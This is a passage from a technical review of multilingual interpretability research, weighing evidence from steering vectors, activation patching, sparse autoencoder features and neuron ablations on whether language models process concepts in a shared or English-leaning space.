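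These results are good evidence that English vectors can act on a shared space. They do not show that English vectors work better there than vectors from other languages, since the sentiment test found no clear advantage for English.

### An English-shaped space or cleaner vectors

Schut and colleagues' inference from their steering results assumes that they estimated the topic vectors equally well in every language. Suppose instead that the concept space is neutral but the estimates contain noise. In an invented example, the true topic direction has length 1, the English vector adds unrelated noise of length 0.3, and the Dutch vector adds noise of length 0.6:

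| Vector | Noise | Cosine with the true topic direction |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| Dutch | 0.6 | 0.86 |

When the two vectors are scaled to equal length, the English vector steers text more strongly towards the topic than the Dutch vector and disrupts the text less, even when the text is in Dutch. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.82, close to the 0.8 that Schut and colleagues measured. A language-neutral space could therefore produce both of their main steering results.

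English vectors had some advantages of this kind. Llama's tokeniser splits the target words into an average of 1.39 tokens in English and about 2.1 in Dutch and German. Mixtral's averages 1.31 in English and 3.52 in Mandarin. Target words also have more forms in other languages, such as French "beau", "bel" and "belle" for "beautiful". With only ten sentences per word, this variation may not average out. Steering worked in only 20–40% of the layers on average, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer, as one might expect from cleaner vectors.

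The English-centric account doesn't straightforwardly predict an English advantage either. If a model converted Dutch sentences perfectly into English-like states, vectors from Dutch sentences would work as well as vectors from English ones, so the English vectors can work better only if the conversion is imperfect. In a neutral space, they would work better if the model mapped Dutch into the shared space less accurately than English. Under both explanations, Dutch sentences give a worse estimate of the topic, and the success rates alone are not enough to tell the explanations apart.

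Averaging over more sentences would help test whether noise explains why English vectors work better. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so going from 10 sentences to 1,000 should cut it to a tenth. If English vectors still worked better with 1,000 sentences, noise would be a poor explanation.

The length of the vectors also matters. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the behaviour of English sentiment vectors to their length. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3.2, English vectors often made the text incoherent at high strength because, they argue, the vectors were too long for languages whose states vary less. Schut and colleagues settled on a strength of 5 for topic vectors. If their English vectors were also longer, those vectors would have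 a stronger effect at the same setting, and the difference would not be evidence of where concepts lie.

### Comparing source languages

A fairer comparison gives all vectors the same length and uses more examples. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, which tests whether steering can make a model use metaphor, idiom, irony or sarcasm. For each language and figure of speech, they averaged the model's states over up to 500 figurative examples and subtracted the average for an equal number of literal image captions. They then asked four models to continue other captions, using prompts that didn't mention figures of speech, and had another model judge the output.

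Steering with vectors from another language raised the share of text with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4% across 408 combinations of model, source language, target language and figure of speech. The results below are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the figures of speech.

| Language of the text | No steering | Its own vector | Vectors from other languages, one at a time | Average of the other languages' vectors | Its own vector without the shared part |
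|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2% | 21.9% | 26.0% | 29.8% | 8.6% |
| Chinese | 14.7% | 28.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 24.2% |
| Bengali | 1.1% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Spanish | 5.4% | 12.9% | 19.4% | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Italian | 7.6% | 23.2% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 19.5% |
| German | 7.8% | 20.2% | 27.2% | 27.7% | 11.4% |

Vectors from other languages steered English text better than the English vector did. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that English gives the best vectors.

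The Bengali results are an even stronger reason not to infer the shape of the concept space from how well a source language's vectors work. In Qwen3-8B, Bengali vectors raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 points, compared with 6.7 for German vectors. Vectors from other languages barely changed the rate in Bengali text. Schut and colleagues' reasoning would imply that Bengali shapes the concept space, which is implausible because the model produces so few figures of speech in Bengali. The examples came from different datasets, so the Bengali ones may simply have given a more useful vector.

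The last column tests what is specific to each language. If $\hat v$ is a language's own vector and $m$ is the average of the others, both of length 1, the leftover part is

$$r = \hat v - (\hat v \cdot m)\,m$$

Liu and colleagues rescaled the leftover part, $r$, to the same length before using it. In all 24 combinations of model and language, $r$ worked less well than the language's own full vector, whereas the average of the other languages' vectors matched or beat the full vector in 15. Much of the effect therefore comes from a direction that languages share. But $r$ still helped in many cases, and for Italian in Qwen3-8B it worked better than the shared direction.

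However, the shared direction may partly reflect genre. Every language's vector contrasts figurative text with image captions, so steering with it could partly work by making text less like a caption. Averages of vectors for other figures of speech also raised the rate, which supports this possibility. Genre is unlikely to explain everything, though, because steering Qwen3-8B across languages still worked on average when literal examples from the figurative datasets replaced the captions.

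Laurent and colleagues compared English vectors with vectors that pool 11 languages. They used lists of positive and negative words to steer sentiment, and counted an output as successful only if it had the right sentiment and stayed in the right language. In Gemma-3, pooling raised the success rate from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa, but the English vectors were slightly better for English, German, Chinese and Japanese. In Qwen-3, the English vectors were clearly better for Chinese, at 53.4% against 48.0% for the pooled vectors.

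The gains in Basque and Hausa suggest that English does not supply everything a sentiment vector needs. But the pooled vector included Basque and Hausa words, which may have produced the gains without making the vector any more language-neutral. Laurent and colleagues attribute the Chinese result to Qwen's specialisation in Chinese, but the vector that worked best there came from English words, and they did not test one made only from Chinese words.

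The effect of steering may also depend on how close the two languages are. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) studies models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and reports the effects of steering the choice of experts instead of the hidden states. Steering towards the experts used for English improved performance by 1.9% on average, and steering towards those used for Chinese improved it by 0.7%. For Japanese, however, steering towards the English experts had no effect, while steering towards the Chinese experts improved performance. This difference would not be expected if the models had a single English-like centre, but the choice of experts is only indirect evidence about where hidden states lie.

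Steering can also change how a model reasons in other languages. In *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) tried to stop models from accepting invalid syllogisms just because their conclusions sound plausible. They trained a classifier to tell valid English arguments from invalid ones using the model's hidden states. For each new argument, they moved the hidden state towards the English average for the predicted class. Average accuracy in nine other languages rose from 65.3% to 83.4% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 77.0% in Llama-3.1-8B.

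Much of this result depends on the classifier, which effectively selects the answer for the model. The result is still evidence for a shared representation, because both the classifier and the averages came from English. Without a comparison with other source languages, the result does not show that English is special.

Maraia and colleagues also trained small neural networks on English examples to turn the state for an argument about flowers into the state for the same argument about "X" and "Y". In Mistral-7B, one network raised accuracy in English from 64.0% to 84.1% but lowered the average in the other languages from 60.1% to 55.7%. When the classifier was right, moving states towards the English averages almost always gave the right answer in every language. In that model, the languages seem to share a broad direction for validity, but the finer detail that the network learned from English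 did not carry over to the other languages.

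## The order in which a model settles content and output language

Patching experiments suggest that languages share concepts, while the logit lens and some steering results suggest a lean towards English. Both could be right if a hidden state holds two separate signals, one for content and one that favours English. Qian and Scherrer (November 2026) looked for such signals by copying hidden states between translation prompts with the same content. They report that the model first shifts towards English, the content appears one layer later, and a specific other language is settled only much later. There is good evidence that the language signal can move without the content. It is less clear that the early signal is a default, since it may just be the language carried over with the copied state.

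### The same sentence in two directions

Qian and Scherrer used Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, for their main experiments. They took sentences that exist in many languages, had the model translate them in several directions, and kept those that it translated well in one direction and badly in another. They judged quality with xCOMET-XL, a model that scores translations from 0 to 1. For example, they found 500 sentences whose translations scored at least 0.90 from Hindi into English and below 0.40 from Kashmiri into Chinese.

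There were 22 such pairs of directions:

- Seven have the same output language, such as Kashmiri to English and Hindi to English. Copying a state cannot change the output language here, so any improvement has to come from the content.
- Nine have the same input language, such as English to Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) and English to Swedish. The model reads the same sentence in both prompts, so these pairs test the choice of output language.
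- Six have neither in common, like the Hindi and Kashmiri example, and both things can change.

They added nine contrasts from Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test available in many languages. Each contrast consists of questions that the model answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in another.

The patch replaces a single vector at a single layer, at the last token of the prompt, which is the colon after the name of the output language or, in the reading test, after "Answer". In translation, the patch applies only while the model produces the first token. The model then generates the rest without the patch and can still attend to the original prompt. The copied state therefore mainly affects how a translation begins, and "content" in these experiments is closer to the next word than to the whole sentence.

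### Four donors

If a state from the Hindi-to-English prompt improves the Kashmiri-to-Chinese one, it may have supplied the meaning of the sentence, the instruction to write English, or something common to all successful translations. Qian and Scherrer separated these with four kinds of donor, meaning the vector that goes into the badly translated prompt (the recipient):

- The matched donor is the state from the well-translated prompt for the same sentence. It contains the right content along with everything else.
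- The shuffled donor comes from the same well-translated direction but from a different sentence, so the language is the same and the content is wrong.
- The mean donor is the average state over all sentences in the well-translated direction, rescaled to the usual length. Whatever is specific to one sentence mostly averages out.
- The mean-difference donor is a steering vector, the average for the good direction minus the average for the bad one, added to the recipient's own state.

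The content of the sentence is probably the cause if only the matched donor has the effect, but it cannot be the cause if all four donors have the same effect.

### First English, then content

In six of the pairs, the donor prompts asked for English and the recipient prompts for another language. The table shows how much each donor improved the output's chrF++ score against the correct English translation. chrF++ measures overlap in characters and words on a scale from 0 to 100.

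| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

Before layer 15, every donor gained less than 2 points. At layer 16 the gains rose sharply for all four, and a state from the wrong sentence worked exactly as well as one from the right sentence. Depending on the pair, 68–94% of the outputs ended up in English. Part of the gain comes just from writing in English letters, and xCOMET-XL rose by only 0.18 or 0.19, so many of the translations were probably still poor. But the change in language clearly did not depend on the sentence's content.

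The content signal appeared after the language signal, at layer 17. In the seven pairs with the same output language, the matched donor raised the score by 1.8 points at that layer, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.4. One layer earlier, the two had differed by only 0.4 points. These effects are small, as expected from a patch that lasts for one token. In the six English pairs, the matched donor also had the larger effect at layer 17, raising the score by 36.1 points compared with 31.8 for the shuffled donor. The two signals therefore add up, as expected if they are separate components of one hidden state.

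The reading test gives a much sharper result. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17, while the shuffled and mean donors levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The unpatched model scored 0.10 because the test used questions it had got wrong, so even a useless patch would raise accuracy towards 0.25. The matched donor also made the model reproduce the donor prompt's answer in 80% of cases at layer 17, up from 30% at layer 16.

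The reading test confirms that an answer becomes available at the last position around layer 17. Qian and Scherrer say that this test, too, shows English appearing before content, but it can't really show this because the answers are the letters A to D, which aren't specific to any language.

They repeated the experiments on two larger models:

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
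| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific other language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Reading accuracy at the final layer, matched donor | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reading accuracy at the final layer, shuffled donor | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The order is the same in all three models. In Llama, though, the switch to English builds up over layers 10–13, and at layer 13 the matched donor is already slightly better than the shuffled one (by 0.7 points out of 46.6). The two steps therefore overlap a little in Llama, and a one-layer gap is weak evidence for separate stages.

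### Default English or the donor's own language

Every donor prompt in the pooled test gave five example translations into English and then ended with the word "English" and a colon. The early signal that Qian and Scherrer call an English default may therefore come from that instruction, which the copied state may contain.

The mean-difference donor is one average subtracted from another, so any bias towards English that all prompts shared equally at layer 16 would cancel out. Since the difference works, prompts for English and prompts for other languages must already differ at that layer in a way that affects the output language. The subtraction could work by adding an instruction to write English or by removing an instruction to write Chinese. The model would be falling back on English as a default only in the second case.

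Donors whose output language is not English provide a better test of whether patching just carries over the donor's language. If it does, a Russian donor should produce Russian from about layer 16. Instead, the switch usually began at layers 22–24 with non-English donors and was much rarer than with English ones. At most, 44% of outputs changed from Khmer to Chinese and 42% from Khmer to Hindi, but only 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

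Two exceptions suggest that the early signal is not only a default to English. Qian and Scherrer describe the early group as well-resourced languages in Latin script, and German is the only output language besides English that fits. The one pair with a German donor therefore appears to have switched early too, which a default to English would not explain. When the recipient prompt asked for Kashmiri, which the model writes very badly, all four donors switched the output at layer 17, including those that asked for Russian and Ukrainian. So the donor's state at layer 17 already specifies Russian or Ukrainian, at least well enough to override a weak competing language.

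The method may partly explain the late switches between related languages. Swedish and Nynorsk sentences can begin with the same word, such as "det" (it). After that first token, the patch no longer applies, and the model continues from a prompt that names Nynorsk and contains five examples of it. The output could therefore stay in Nynorsk even if the copied state already specified Swedish. An English first word such as "The" makes the rest of the sentence much more likely to be in English. The layer for "specific other language" in the table comes from only the Swedish and Russian pairs, where at most about 18 of 148 and 12 of 151 outputs, respectively, changed language.

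Studies that score only the next word find an earlier switch. In Dumas and colleagues' word translations, Llama-2-7B had settled on Italian by layer 12, close to where English appears in Llama-3.1-8B. *Separating Syntax from Language* gives an example from Llama 3 8B in which Dutch replaces French from layer 17, seven layers before where Qian and Scherrer place such choices in the closely related Llama 3.1.

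Layer 24 is therefore more likely to be the point after which the rest of the prompt can no longer override the requested language than the point where a model first represents it.

The best evidence for a default is that the probability of English function words rises and then falls under the logit lens. When Gemma translated from English into Nynorsk, their probability was about 1% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% at layer 33. This test involves no donor, so the words could not have come from a copied state, although they might have come from the English input. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at 5–10% until layer 23, then rose to 38% at layer 24 and 97% by layer 33. The English words peak six layers after the donors' switch to English, so the two may not be the same signal.

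Counting how often a Russian or Chinese donor turns a Khmer translation into English at layer 16 would help settle the matter. Qian and Scherrer's measure would record such outputs only as "other".

### Sparse features and the two language signals

Qian and Scherrer also used sparse autoencoders to test whether a few identifiable features carry the language signals. The activity of each feature, and the hidden state rebuilt from the active ones, are

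$$a(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_f a_f(h)\, d_f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a_f(h)$ is the activity of feature $f$, $d_f$ is its direction in hidden-state space, and $\sigma$ sets weak activities to zero. The autoencoders for Gemma have about 262,000 features, of which 100–150 are active on a typical state. The rebuilt state $\hat h$ differs from the original by 4–10% of its length.

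For each pair, the researchers took the mean-difference vector $r$ and measured how much of it the directions of the 50 top-ranked features could reproduce:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{\beta}\lVert r - X\beta\rVert^2}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

The columns of $X$ are the 50 directions, and $\beta$ holds the best weights for combining them. For the switch to English, $R^2$ was 0.80 at layer 13, 0.48 at layer 15, 0.54 at layer 16 and 0.76 at layer 17. The features capture the vector worst at the layers where it starts to work. Even so, 50 random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would give an $R^2$ of only about 0.02.

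They then edited the features directly, removing those associated with the recipient's language, adding those associated with English, or both. With these edits, 0–5% of outputs were in English, the same as with no intervention, compared with 76–97% with the full donors. Using more features or four times the strength did not help.

The vector separating Swedish from Nynorsk, or Russian from Ukrainian, gave the reverse result. At layers 24–25, 50 features reproduced 91–95% of it, but editing them did not change the output language. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a signal can be sparse without being causally effective at that position, and effective without being sparse. The second claim is better supported than the first. For the related languages, replacing the entire state with the matched donor's switched only 6–7% of outputs, against 0–3% with no patch, so editing a few features was unlikely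 to change the language.

In other settings, late sparse features do control the output language. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed a single feature in Gemma-2-9B while it continued English prompts. With the best feature and layer, the output was in the target language 98% of the time for Chinese, 94% for Japanese, 89% for Spanish and 85% for French. Steering worked best in the middle-to-late layers, and layers 29–36 of 42 preserved meaning best for Spanish and French. The prompts did not request a language or include examples of one, so the feature had weaker language cues to override than in a translation prompt. The languages were also much easier to tell apart than Swedish and Nynorsk.

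English may be the exception. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features in Llama-3.1-8B that are active on every sentence in a language but not on random sequences of tokens. They found fewer than five per language. Removing the top two made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected the others, especially in later layers. Removing the English features, however, had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts and so is spread over many features. That would fit with a concept space biased towards English, and with the failure to switch Gemma to English using a few features. But their filter could also explain the result. A random sample of the vocabulary contains many English words and fragments, so English features might also be active on the random sequences, and the method would discard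 them.

A further test on Gemma supports the estimate of the layer at which content arrives. Qian and Scherrer removed from each matched donor the features that were not common to nearly all sentences in the pair. This improved the output by 4.6 points at layer 16, as if it had removed noise, but lowered it by 3.6 points at layer 17 and 18.5 at layer 28. Removing the same amount from randomly chosen features gave worse results at layers 16 and 17, so the loss from layer 17 on depends on which features are removed.

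None of the feature results clearly carries over to the other models. By the same measure, the autoencoders recover only 45–73% of the state in Qwen and 26–55% in Llama. Feature edits again failed to switch Qwen to English, but the autoencoders miss so much of the state that this is weak evidence. The researchers did not run that test on Llama.

### Why recalling facts seems to reverse the order

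*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* seemed to contradict the order found in word translation, where the model settles the output language before the concept. It tested XGLM and EuroLLM, which are decoder-only models like Llama, and mT5, which has a separate encoder. The experiments also copied the state at the last token, always from an English prompt, and varied the subject, the relation (such as "capital of") and the language.

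Copying the state for "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "La capital de Alemania es" often made the model answer "Berlin", with the English spelling. The copied state had supplied the output language but not yet the answer, since the model still took Germany from the Spanish prompt. In EuroLLM, this happened in 12–76% of cases, depending on the language. The opposite result, "París" with its Spanish accent, never occurred in more than 7% of cases.

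In another test, the same English state was inserted into a Spanish prompt about France's official language. The model often answered "París", so the state had supplied the relation (capital) while the Spanish prompt still determined the output language. EuroLLM gave this kind of answer in 42–71% of cases for six of the seven languages with a reasonable number of examples, but in only 4% for the seventh, Vietnamese.

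The model therefore settles the relation first, then the output language, then the answer. This order appears to reverse the translation result only if the relation counts as the content. The relation corresponds to the task of translating, which is the same in every translation prompt, so Dumas and colleagues could not have observed when the model settles it. The answer corresponds to their concept, and in both studies the model settles it after the language.

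| Study | Task | Output language of the donor | Order at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | translating words | Italian | language, concept |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | translating phrases and short sentences | several | word order, language, concept |
| Qian and Scherrer | translating sentences | English and others | English, content, other languages |
| *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* | recalling facts | English | relation, language, answer |

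Function vectors provide separate evidence that models represent the task of translating apart from the output language. A function vector represents a task as the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads (the parts of a layer that read from other positions). In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) chose the heads that did most to restore correct translations when the example pairs were scrambled, then added the resulting vector to the hidden state for a new English word. A vector built from English-to-French, English-to-German or English-to-Spanish examples made the right translations more probable in ten languages, including Russian and Hindi. Six to eight of the top ten heads were the same for all the directions tested. The method favours this outcome to some extent, because the scrambled examples still show which language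 to write in, so it selects heads that match words with their translations.

*Separating Syntax from Language* adds word order as another early step. In one example, the recipient prompt translates "green car" into French, which puts the noun first ("voiture verte"), and the donor prompt translates "red chair" into Dutch, which puts the adjective first ("rode stoel"). The unpatched answer is "voiture". Copying the donor's state into the recipient prompt at layer 14 of Llama 3 8B changes the answer to "verte", the French adjective, which would come first in Dutch word order. At layer 17 the answer becomes "groene", Dutch for "green", and at layer 19 it becomes "rode", Dutch for "red". This sequence of word order, then language, then content held in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, though on average the word-order step alone raised the probability of the expected word by at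 most 10 percentage points.

A result from the same study is evidence against literal translation into English. When Llama 3 translates the German for "the red apple" into French, the lens gives "apple" before the French word. The intermediate word is English but follows French word order, which puts the noun first, where an English sentence would have "red". This would be expected if the model represents only the next concept and that concept happens to decode as English. mGPT, a small model trained on a balanced mix of languages, showed no English in its middle layers but still settled the language before the concept, so settling the language first does not depend on an English phase.

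The apparent reversal comes from the task, specifically from which parts of it the researchers varied. Token position cannot explain it, since all four studies patch the last token of the prompt. The choice of model is also an unlikely explanation, because language precedes the answer in Llama-2, Llama 3, Aya Expanse, mGPT, XGLM and EuroLLM. Architecture does affect the earlier step, however. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers, possibly because the decoder can read the encoder's finished output at every layer and does not need to collect the two at different times.

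## Neurons, features and circuits that languages share

Copying a hidden state into another prompt moves everything in that state at once. To find out which parts of a model are used for every language and which for only one, researchers study single neurons, the features that sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn, and circuits, which are sets of neurons or features that together produce an answer.

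### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, used when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced the parts of each layer that process one position at a time with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. They then estimated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, discarded the weak contributions, and grouped features with related meanings by hand.

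The three circuits have much the same layout. Features for small size are active at the word "small", "petit" or 小. At the last position, antonym features help turn small size into large size, which activates features that promote words for "large". Other features detect the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and select the word in that language. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three circuits after pruning. A feature can therefore be active in all three languages but matter to the answer in only some of them.

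The researchers then replaced one part of the circuit at a time:

| Part | Features removed | Features added | Answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym, in the middle layers | synonym, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | small size, at the word itself | heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
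| Language | the prompt's language, in the first few layers | another language | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

The results of swapping the operation and operand are strong evidence against separate circuits for each language. If French had its own antonym circuit, features taken from an English prompt should have had no effect in it. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, and this threshold was similar in English, French and Chinese. If the operation were tied to English, the features should have needed higher activation in French and Chinese.

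But like the averaging experiments, the swaps don't rule out internal translation, because English features would also work if the model first translated "petit" into "small". The language swap shows only that later layers can combine the same operation and operand with a different output language, as Dumas and colleagues found for single concepts.

The method also misses part of the circuit, because the antonym features act partly by changing which positions the model attends to, and the transcoder does not cover attention. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists, not that it is typical.

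Later work at Anthropic found more than one way that a model can represent which language it is reading. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a set of directions that each correspond to a word the model could produce. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains that the researchers found these directions by estimating, for every token in the vocabulary, which direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

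Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So Claude does not use a single representation both to answer questions about the language and to keep writing in it. Finding a language's name in the middle layers therefore does not reliably show which language the model will write.

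### Sharing by depth, model size and script

One antonym could be a special case, so Lindsey and colleagues also measured sharing in paragraphs on many topics, which they had Claude translate into French and Chinese. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active anywhere in two versions of a paragraph, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as a baseline for how many features translations share. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet.

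The overlap also grows with the length of the text, as Jermyn and Gurnee found in *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. They then compared the overlap between the first sentences of English and French paragraphs with the overlap between the last sentences, which are about as long. The last sentences overlapped more than the first in translations but less in unrelated paragraphs, a pattern that would not appear if longer texts only gave stray activations more chances to coincide. The model seems to build a fuller representation of the content as it processes more text, so very short prompts may understate how much languages share in ordinary text.

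English and French have many word fragments in common, so some of their overlap could come from spelling. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, separated spelling from meaning by using Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting a sentence from one script to the other keeps its words but gives the model entirely different tokens. Karne wrote 30 sets of sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and compared the features active at the last token in five Gemma 3 models.

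| Sentences compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The same sentence in two scripts | 0.58 |
| A sentence and its paraphrase in one script (English included) | 0.54 |
| A sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in two scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

If two states have the same number of active features, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of each state's active features are also active in the other. Changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording the sentence did, so shared tokens can't be the main reason for the overlap, at least in Gemma. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts also overlapped more than unrelated sentences in Serbian and English, which suggests that some features mark text as Serbian in either script.

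The overlap depended heavily on model size. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the same sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.50, only slightly above the 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, with 27 billion, the overlaps were 0.65 and 0.21.

Karne's test cannot distinguish a language-neutral representation from an English one, because a model that translated both versions into English would also show high overlap. The test also measures only which features are active, not whether the model's output depends on them.

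### Switching off shared neurons and features

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, switched off neurons in open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They studied 20 models and treated each row or column of a model's weight matrices as a neuron. A neuron $n$ belongs to language $\ell$ if setting it to zero changes the model's output $M(x)$ by at least a threshold $\sigma$ for every sentence $x$ in a sample of that language:

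$$N_\ell = \{\,n : \lVert M(x) - M_{\ominus n}(x)\rVert_2 \ge \sigma \ \text{ for all } x \in \ell\,\}$$

Here $M_{\ominus n}$ is the model without neuron $n$. In practice, the researchers approximated this by measuring the change in the output of the neuron's own layer. They used 1,000 web sentences in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. Neurons that belong to all six languages are "shared", and a language's remaining neurons are "exclusive" to it:

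$$N_{\text{shared}} = \bigcap_{\ell} N_\ell, \qquad N_\ell^{\text{excl}} = N_\ell \setminus N_{\text{shared}}$$

The word "exclusive" is misleading, since a neuron that serves every language except Swahili counts as exclusive to each of the other five.

Each group made up roughly 0.3% of a model's neurons. Switching off either group made the model much worse at predicting text, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. Since all six languages depend on the shared neurons, the model can't process each language with an entirely separate set. But the shared neurons need not represent meaning, since a neuron that keeps hidden states at their normal scale, for example, would also be necessary in every language.

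The number of shared neurons relative to exclusive ones rose with each generation of a model series. Within a series, it correlated strongly with scores on multilingual tests (0.92 on average), though a group such as the 7B Qwen models has only three members. The shared neurons also became more important. Chen and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for each neuron they switched off:

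$$\text{Imp}^\ell = \frac{\Delta\text{PPL}^\ell_{\text{shared}} \,/\, |N_{\text{shared}}|}{\Delta\text{PPL}^\ell_{\text{excl}} \,/\, |N^{\text{excl}}_\ell|}$$

In the first Llama and in Qwen1.5, shared and exclusive neurons mattered about equally. In Qwen2.5, switching off the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than switching off the exclusive ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that shared neurons have become language-agnostic and support abstract thought.

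They reason that shared and exclusive neurons should matter equally if they do similar work, because the same criterion selects both. But a shared neuron has to pass the threshold on 6,000 sentences, while an exclusive one may have to pass it on only 1,000, so shared neurons should have larger effects from the start. This doesn't explain why the importance of shared neurons grew between model generations, which is the more interesting result. Perplexity also rises exponentially with a model's average error, so the enormous values show that the newer models broke down without their shared neurons, but not what those neurons do.

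The result is also compatible with an English-centric model. If a model translated Swahili into English and then processed the English, processing Swahili would use nearly all the neurons used for English, plus some of its own. English would then have few exclusive neurons. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons and the overall importance score are both averaged over the six languages, so neither can show this asymmetry.

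Chen and colleagues also trained one group of neurons at a time on general text and tested the models on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. They expected the most advanced model to gain most from training its exclusive neurons, because its shared ones had little left to learn. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the exclusive neurons raised the average score by 4.0 points. However, training the exclusive neurons also raised scores more than training the shared ones in the least advanced model, Llama-3.2-1B (4.2 against 3.1 points). In Llama-3.2-3B, training random neurons raised the German score by 6.0 points, so the results for individual languages are noisy.

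There is better evidence that weak performance in a language comes from the parts of the model specific to that language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* trained a multilingual model further on Arabic, German or Chinese and compared its features before and after. The features changed most in the last layers, where the language-specific ones are concentrated.

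Neurons are imprecise units for such experiments because a single neuron can have several unrelated roles. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) cite a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They instead used sparse autoencoders to study grammar in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B.

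Researchers trained classifiers for each of 23 languages to recognise grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense from the middle layer (16 of 32) of two models. They listed the 32 features with the largest estimated effect on each classifier. For the same property, the lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, and the overlap was similar in both models. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

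In Llama, removing every feature that appeared in the lists of at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%. A small set of shared features therefore carries most of the grammatical information that the classifiers use, which rules out each language encoding it mainly in its own features.

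The autoencoders may exaggerate the sharing because the researchers trained them on mostly English text. They contain few features that could belong to Finnish alone, so they have to represent Finnish with features learned from English. The researchers confirmed that the autoencoders reconstruct hidden states well in other languages, but an autoencoder could do this and still miss finer distinctions. The cross-layer transcoders avoid the problem because their training text was balanced across languages.

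Gender provides some evidence that models don't literally translate their input into English. French "table" is feminine and German "Tisch" is masculine, but English "table" has no gender. A model that worked from an English translation would lose this information, so a feature in its middle layers could not represent it. The argument is weaker if the shared feature mostly tracks whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, because English pronouns also mark that.

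### Exchanging features between languages

Removing features from a classifier's input doesn't show that the model itself uses them, so Brinkmann and colleagues changed a single feature while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set the feature to a multiple of its normal maximum, then checked whether the translation had changed, for example from present to past tense or from singular to plural.

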